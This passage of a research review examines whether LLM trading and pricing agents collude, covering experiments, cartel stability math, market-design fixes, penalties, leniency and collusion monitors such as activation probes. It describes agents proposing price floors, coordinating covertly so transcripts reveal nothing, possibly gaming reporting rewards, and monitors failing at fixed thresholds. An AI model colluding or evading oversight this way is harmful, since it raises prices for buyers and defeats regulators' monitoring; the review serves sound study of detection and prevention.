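The Gemini market moved away from the competitive price after that first round. Its average price rose to $2.26 in the second round and stayed above $2.15, while trades fell from 5.4 to 4.1 per round by the end. This may have been collusion that began after the first round, or it may have been stubborn haggling, since the market lost many trades that would have benefited both sides.

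The strongest contrary evidence comes from informed traders in a securities market. None of the ready-made models that Tran and Yu tested as traders earned more than the competitive profit. GPT-5.5, the most advanced of them, placed orders very close to the competitive size whether noise trading was light or heavy. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. In two others, its prices were still falling after 100 rounds, although we would expect them to rise if sellers gradually learned to collude.

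In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price of a simulated asset moved closer to its true value as LLM traders replaced noise traders. Colluding traders would have held back their trading and left the price further from that value. But almost any informed trader brings the price closer to true value than random orders do, so this comparison would not reveal whether the LLM traders were holding back slightly.

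Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which let them count how often each strategy came up. One rival cheated repeatedly and would have stopped only if the model had started a costly price war. In about 40,000 responses to this cheating, the models tried such a price war only 5 to 23 times in each of nine training runs. Instead, they readily copied the rival's lower price. If larger models behave the same way, agents may think of forming a cartel early but not think of how to enforce it until very late.

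Trying high prices early can also leave an agent with less profit than its rival. Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM seller with an algorithm that could use the rival's price to calculate what it would have earned at every other price. The LLM seller kept its price high, and the algorithm stayed one or two price steps below it. After about 200 rounds the LLM seller abandoned the high price, and both prices fell. The algorithm earned 71 per cent of the combined profit over the 300 rounds.

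*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that collusion takes longer to develop as sellers are added. Three sellers took 208 rounds on average to settle on a common price and four took 542, while five did not settle within 1,000. The paper puts the five sellers' average price of $1.51 only 3 per cent above the competitive level, but it uses the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47. By the same demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31. The actual average was about 15 per cent above that, so the five sellers were not fully competing even without a common price.

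### The claim that survives

The evidence supports a much narrower claim than Ghaemi's. Some LLM sellers propose a price floor or a division of the market within the first few rounds when their goal is to maximise profit over many rounds, they have a few rivals, and they can message those rivals privately. The sellers may not keep to these proposals, and the proposals may not raise their profits.

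It is not yet known how common such proposals are. The percentages from the sealed-bid auction cover whole games, so a scheme in round 8 counts as much as one in round 1. Most runs of Huang and colleagues' pricing game did not end in collusion, although the sellers could talk in every round. The newest vending machine competitors did not collude at all in four games. For securities traders, the evidence of early proposals comes mainly from one small model, whose messages led to no enforcement.

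## What makes collusion fail: market conditions, rules and monitoring

Market conditions can break up a cartel of trading agents without any action by a regulator. The cartel may have too many rivals, its members may be unable to watch each other, or outsiders may take the profit that members give up. Where the market doesn't prevent collusion, designers and regulators can add rules, penalties and monitoring, but researchers have tested few of these on AI agents.

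### More traders

The earlier two-trader example extends to any number of traders. If *n* traders compete, each buys 12/(*n* + 1) units, and if they act as one firm, each buys 6/*n*. With permanent competition as the punishment, each has reason to hold back only if

δ ≥ (*n* + 1)² / (*n*² + 6*n* + 1)

| Traders | Each earns by competing | Each earns by holding back | A cheat earns in one round | Minimum δ |
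|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 20.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 9 | 14.06 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.20 | 12.96 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 3.60 | 10.89 | 0.75 |

As a colluding group grows, each member's share of the joint profit shrinks, but a member who cheats can still take a large profit at the others' expense. In a group of ten, cheating triples a member's profit for that round. However, the condition for sustaining collusion becomes stricter only slowly as the group grows, and ten patient traders could in principle collude indefinitely.

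Agents may find it harder to agree than the formula suggests. The table below covers the experiments with two to five LLM sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The benchmarks are calculated from the paper's demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price charged | Joint-profit price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | $1.92 | 73% |
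| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | $2.10 | 26% |

Three sellers colluded more successfully than two, reaching the joint-profit price of $2.00. They may have settled there partly because it is a round number. Collusion weakened with four sellers and again with five. With five, the lowest price in the final round averaged $1.51.

### Entry and outside arbitrage

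A cartel's profits also attract newcomers. Suppose our two traders each buy 3 units, and a third trader arrives. Its best order is half of 12 − 6, or 3. The price then rises by 9 and each trader earns 9. Three competing traders would earn the same, so the original pair gains nothing from its restraint.

The pair could invite the newcomer to join the cartel. But if taking part in the market costs each trader 5 per round, a cartel that admits everyone will grow to seven members, each earning about 5.14 and keeping 0.14 after costs. Without a cartel, only four traders would enter, and each would keep 0.76.

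The entry of a new competitor has ended coordination among human firms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how France's three mobile phone operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three existing operators then launched low-cost brands. The LLM seller experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* do not test the effect of entry, because the number of sellers is fixed in each run.

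Arbitrage can do even more damage to a cartel in securities. Suppose the same asset also trades on a second, competitive exchange, where good news has raised its price by 8. Our two traders limit their buying on the first exchange, so its price rises by only 6. Arbitrageurs buy 2 units there and sell them on the second exchange, which closes the price gap. Each cartel member now gains 4 on each of its 3 units, for a total of 12, less than the 16 it would have earned by competing.

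This protection works only if outsiders can trade enough. In the follow-up study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the speculators could sustain their bubbles partly because arbitrageurs could trade only limited amounts. The protection also fails if the same informed traders hold back on both exchanges, because no price gap appears.

### Noise and hidden orders

Hiding prices or orders makes cheating harder to detect. Let ρ be the chance that the others notice a cheat and compete for good. By the condition in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, restraint can last if

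δ ≥ (gain from cheating once) / (gain from cheating once + ρ × loss per round afterwards)

For two traders the gain is 2.25 and the loss is 2. Applying the condition to larger groups shows how quickly poor detection undermines them:

| Chance of detection | Minimum δ, two traders | Minimum δ, five traders | Minimum δ, ten traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
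| 20% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These figures make collusion look easier to sustain than it is because they assume that only cheating triggers the punishment. In a noisy securities market, a member that hasn't cheated may also trigger it.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, hiding one seller's view of its rival's prices lowered the average price from $1.80 to $1.58. In the run the paper describes in detail, the uninformed seller stayed at $1.60 despite its rival's attempts to raise prices. The informed seller then settled at $1.55 to win more customers. No agreement formed in this run, whereas the formula describes one that forms and then breaks down.

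Noise does not help against every kind of restraint, since it strengthened the learning bias of the Q-learning traders described earlier.

### Different goals and different models

Mixing different kinds of agents can disrupt collusion, but the effect depends on how the agents differ and how researchers measure it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a patient DeepSeek seller paired with one that cared only about the current round charged an average of $1.62, compared with $1.80 when both sellers were patient.

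With GPT-5-mini, the average price also fell, from $2.31 for two patient sellers to $2.00 for a mixed pair and $2.09 when one seller had less data. But joint profit is highest at $1.92, so the patient pair lost many sales by charging too much. By the demand formula, two sellers charging $2.31 earn about 7 per cent more than competing sellers, while two charging $2.00 earn about 49 per cent more, so the mixed pair colluded better when measured by profit.

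Using models from different developers does not reliably prevent collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a copy of itself and with each of the other two. On a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), the three identical pairs averaged 2.98 and the three mixed pairs averaged 3.22.

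### From simulated markets to real ones

Most simulations have a handful of agents, one or two products and no new entrants. Large stock markets have many more traders and venues, and orders are usually anonymous. Aldridge describes high-frequency traders competing in races that last microseconds, and a language model usually needs far longer than that to write an answer. These differences should make collusion harder for LLM agents than it is in most experiments.

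A market's size alone does not prevent collusion. Foreign exchange is among the largest markets in the world, yet traders at several major banks coordinated in a chat room called "The Cartel", and four banks pleaded guilty in 2015. Some securities trade through a few dealers who quote prices to individual customers, and those markets are more like the simulations.

LLM agents have already traded with real money, but in conditions that left little room for collusion. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. The accounts were tiny compared with the market, so the models could not have moved prices much by jointly trading less aggressively.

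Firms have also let AI influence prices outside securities markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives two examples, neither of which shows collusion: Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop, and Delta Air Lines uses generative AI for part of its domestic ticket pricing.

The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), studied software that became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. In an early version of the study, margins in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

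This pattern fits tacit collusion, because a single station with better software should also have been able to raise its margin. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, and the study covers neither LLM agents nor securities.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that advanced trading models might facilitate collusion or other manipulation without their managers intending it or knowing about it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* quotes a senior US Justice Department official's warning about possible "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". EU securities rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their orders for manipulation and to be able to cancel them all at once. However, a firm that sees only its own cautious orders would struggle to recognise collusion in them.

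No court or regulator is publicly known to have proved that autonomous AI trading agents colluded. This is only weak evidence that none have, because agents can collude by competing less aggressively, which leaves no written agreement, and outsiders rarely know what the competitive price would be. In the proven cases involving pricing software, people had agreed to collude. In 2015, for example, an online poster seller in the United States admitted agreeing with competitors to fix prices and using software to do it.

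### A prohibition in the prompt

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest safeguard to apply, but its effects vary widely. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how. In five runs, the average price charged by two patient sellers fell from $2.31 to $1.04, which was close to their cost of $1 and well below the competitive price.

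At $1.04, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have good reason to remove the instruction, and outsiders could not easily check whether it had.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied a different market, in which two firms chose how much of two products to make. They found that adding a written "constitution" to the firms' prompts, prohibiting collusion and market division, had almost no overall effect. The average collusion score was 3.02 over 90 runs with the constitution and 3.10 over 90 runs without it. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini ran both. Each pair of models had 15 runs per condition, so chance may explain part of these changes.

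GPT-5 Mini overreacted to a ban in one market and ignored it in another. This may be because a seller can obey a ban on high prices simply by cutting its price, whereas a firm told not to divide the market has to stop specialising. Specialising may look like ordinary good business to a firm that makes one product more cheaply.

### Published rules with penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested rules with penalties. Their system, which they call a governance graph, is a published chart of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can then be warned, fined and finally suspended. It can return to good standing when a sanction expires or by earning credits for better conduct.

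An ordinary program, with no language model, checks the market's public record for four signs:

- Firms change their output in the same direction at once.
- Firms' outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a product.
- A firm concentrates on one product.

A second program applies the penalties. Fines are 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Each round, every firm receives a notice listing what the program monitors, the firm's current status and how to recover from a penalty.

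A penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least the profit from colluding. Our two traders each gain 2 per round by holding back. If the program catches them half the time, a penalty of 4 is enough, but if it catches them one time in ten, the penalty must be at least 20.

The average collusion score fell to 1.82 under these rules, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 per cent to 5.6 per cent. All six pairings improved. If the rules had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

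The published threat of penalties alone was not enough to make the firms comply. The program warned or penalised firms in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also blocked 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that the rules helped buyers. The program penalised market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from the same two measures. Firms could therefore improve their scores by avoiding the monitored behaviour, even if they colluded in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

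The score also measures how firms divide the market, not what buyers pay. The experiment follows an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Given the demand and unequal costs in that experiment, competing firms would each make about 47 units of the product they make more cheaply and 27 of the other. A split of 80 and 5 counts as severe collusion by this score, but it would leave buyers better off than competition would, because total output of each product would rise from 73 to 85 and its price would fall from about $63 to $57.50.

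Idowu and colleagues describe another test of penalties, in which Chica and co-authors used Q-learning agents to set prices for competing platforms. Each agent lost reward when its price exceeded the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. This rule discourages an agent from raising its price first, but it would not penalise agents already charging the same high price.

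### Changing the market's design

An exchange can also make coordination harder through its trading rules. Bidders in an open auction see each other's bids, so they can signal to each other and punish a cheat immediately. Sealed bids let a member undercut the cartel before anyone notices. Authorities can also limit what firms announce, as when the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future price rises.

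In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, LLM sellers competed harder when they could not see rivals' prices. But sealed bids did not prevent collusion in the auction described earlier, because the LLM sellers could agree on prices through the chat tool. A designer therefore also has to restrict messages, which can interfere with legitimate business.

Securities markets have two established ways to limit what traders see: dark pools, which hide orders until they trade, and batch auctions. In a simulation that Aldridge reports, dark pools produced 17 per cent more total benefit for traders than an ordinary exchange with visible orders, and the ordinary exchange produced 52 per cent more than batch auctions. Batch auctions do worse partly because even urgent traders must wait for the next one.

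Real markets also show this drawback. Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. According to research that Aldridge reviews, shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.

These comparisons show only the designs' possible drawbacks, because they do not measure collusion. Batch auctions may not stop price-trigger strategies at all, since traders can still see the price each auction produces.

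### Leniency and other borrowed measures

Authorities often break human cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck manufacturer MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while other members paid €2.93 billion in total.

Idowu and colleagues propose a similar system for AI agents, in which the first agent to stop colluding and hand over its records avoids a penalty. They also suggest rewarding agents that report others. These proposals are mostly untested.

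A reward for informing would have to be large if the agents are patient. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra 2 per round from colluding is worth 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 to each of our traders. An agent that expects no discovery would need a reward of more than 40 to give up the agreement.

Under a design by Banerjee, an authority doesn't pay for confessions. It promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price if rivals punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller then rushes to cut first, prices return to the competitive level and the authority pays nothing. In practice, the authority would need to distinguish punishment from competition, and the same action can be both. For example, if one of our traders starts buying 4 units after the other cheats, it is punishing the other trader and also competing with it.

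Leniency also assumes that a member knows about the cartel. A Q-learning agent could disclose only a table of numbers, and an LLM agent might falsely accuse a rival or alternate between colluding and reporting to collect rewards. A developer can also copy or slightly alter a penalised agent and present it as new. Offering leniency to firms instead would avoid some of these problems, because a firm can hand over its agents' messages and cannot replace itself so easily. But this would work only if the firm had noticed the collusion.

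### Watching trades and messages

Investigators already search bidding records for signs of human cartels, such as unusually similar bids or firms taking turns to win. Idowu and colleagues review studies showing that some programs trained on cartels in one country can detect them in another, and that others work when only some bidders collude. These programs learn from known cartels, but there are no proven AI trading cartels to train them on. Agents that share a model may also act alike without colluding, which could cause false alarms.

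Messages provide clearer evidence when agents discuss their plans, but *Colosseum* found that agents may not carry those plans out. Agents can also collude without any coordination being visible in their messages. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one set of simulations by other researchers, a reader could find coordination in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

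An overseer that reads messages can also change how agents behave, though in the metal auction described earlier it had almost no effect on sellers under pressure from management.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Rose and colleagues instead examined the models' activations, the large sets of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations of agents told to collude from those of honest agents. The training examples came from committees of four agents voting on decisions in medicine, finance and other fields.

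The probe scores each agent, and a second step combines the scores for the group. One method uses the highest score. Another compares the two highest with the two lowest, which suits a group of four with two colluders but assumes that the monitor knows the number of colluders.

Rose and colleagues tested the probes on unfamiliar tasks without retraining them. One was a card game designed so that the transcripts would not reveal the collusion. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts and was given training examples caught 11 of 20 collusive runs. The best probe-based method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

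The method would be harder to use than these results suggest. No single way of combining the agents' scores worked best across all tasks, so a monitor would not know in advance which to choose. The card game also had only 40 runs.

A monitor must also decide what score should trigger an alarm. Suppose 1 per cent of trading sessions involve collusion, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest sessions. Only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which agents knew they were being monitored. The probes still mostly ranked collusive runs above honest ones, but they could miss many more collusive runs if the alarm threshold stayed the same.

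The probes' main limitation in detecting uninstructed collusion is that they were trained on agents that researchers had told to collude. They worked only partly on agents that had begun to collude by themselves. A monitor would also need access to the activations of every agent it checks, and rival trading firms are unlikely to share them.

### Who can apply the safeguards

A firm that runs every agent in a market can inspect their messages and change their prompts. Reid and colleagues point out that this control weakens when agents belong to different organisations. On a shared exchange, the operator can set common rules and see everyone's orders, but may have no access to the models or to messages traders exchange elsewhere. When agents deal with each other on the open internet, there may be no central authority that can impose even common rules.
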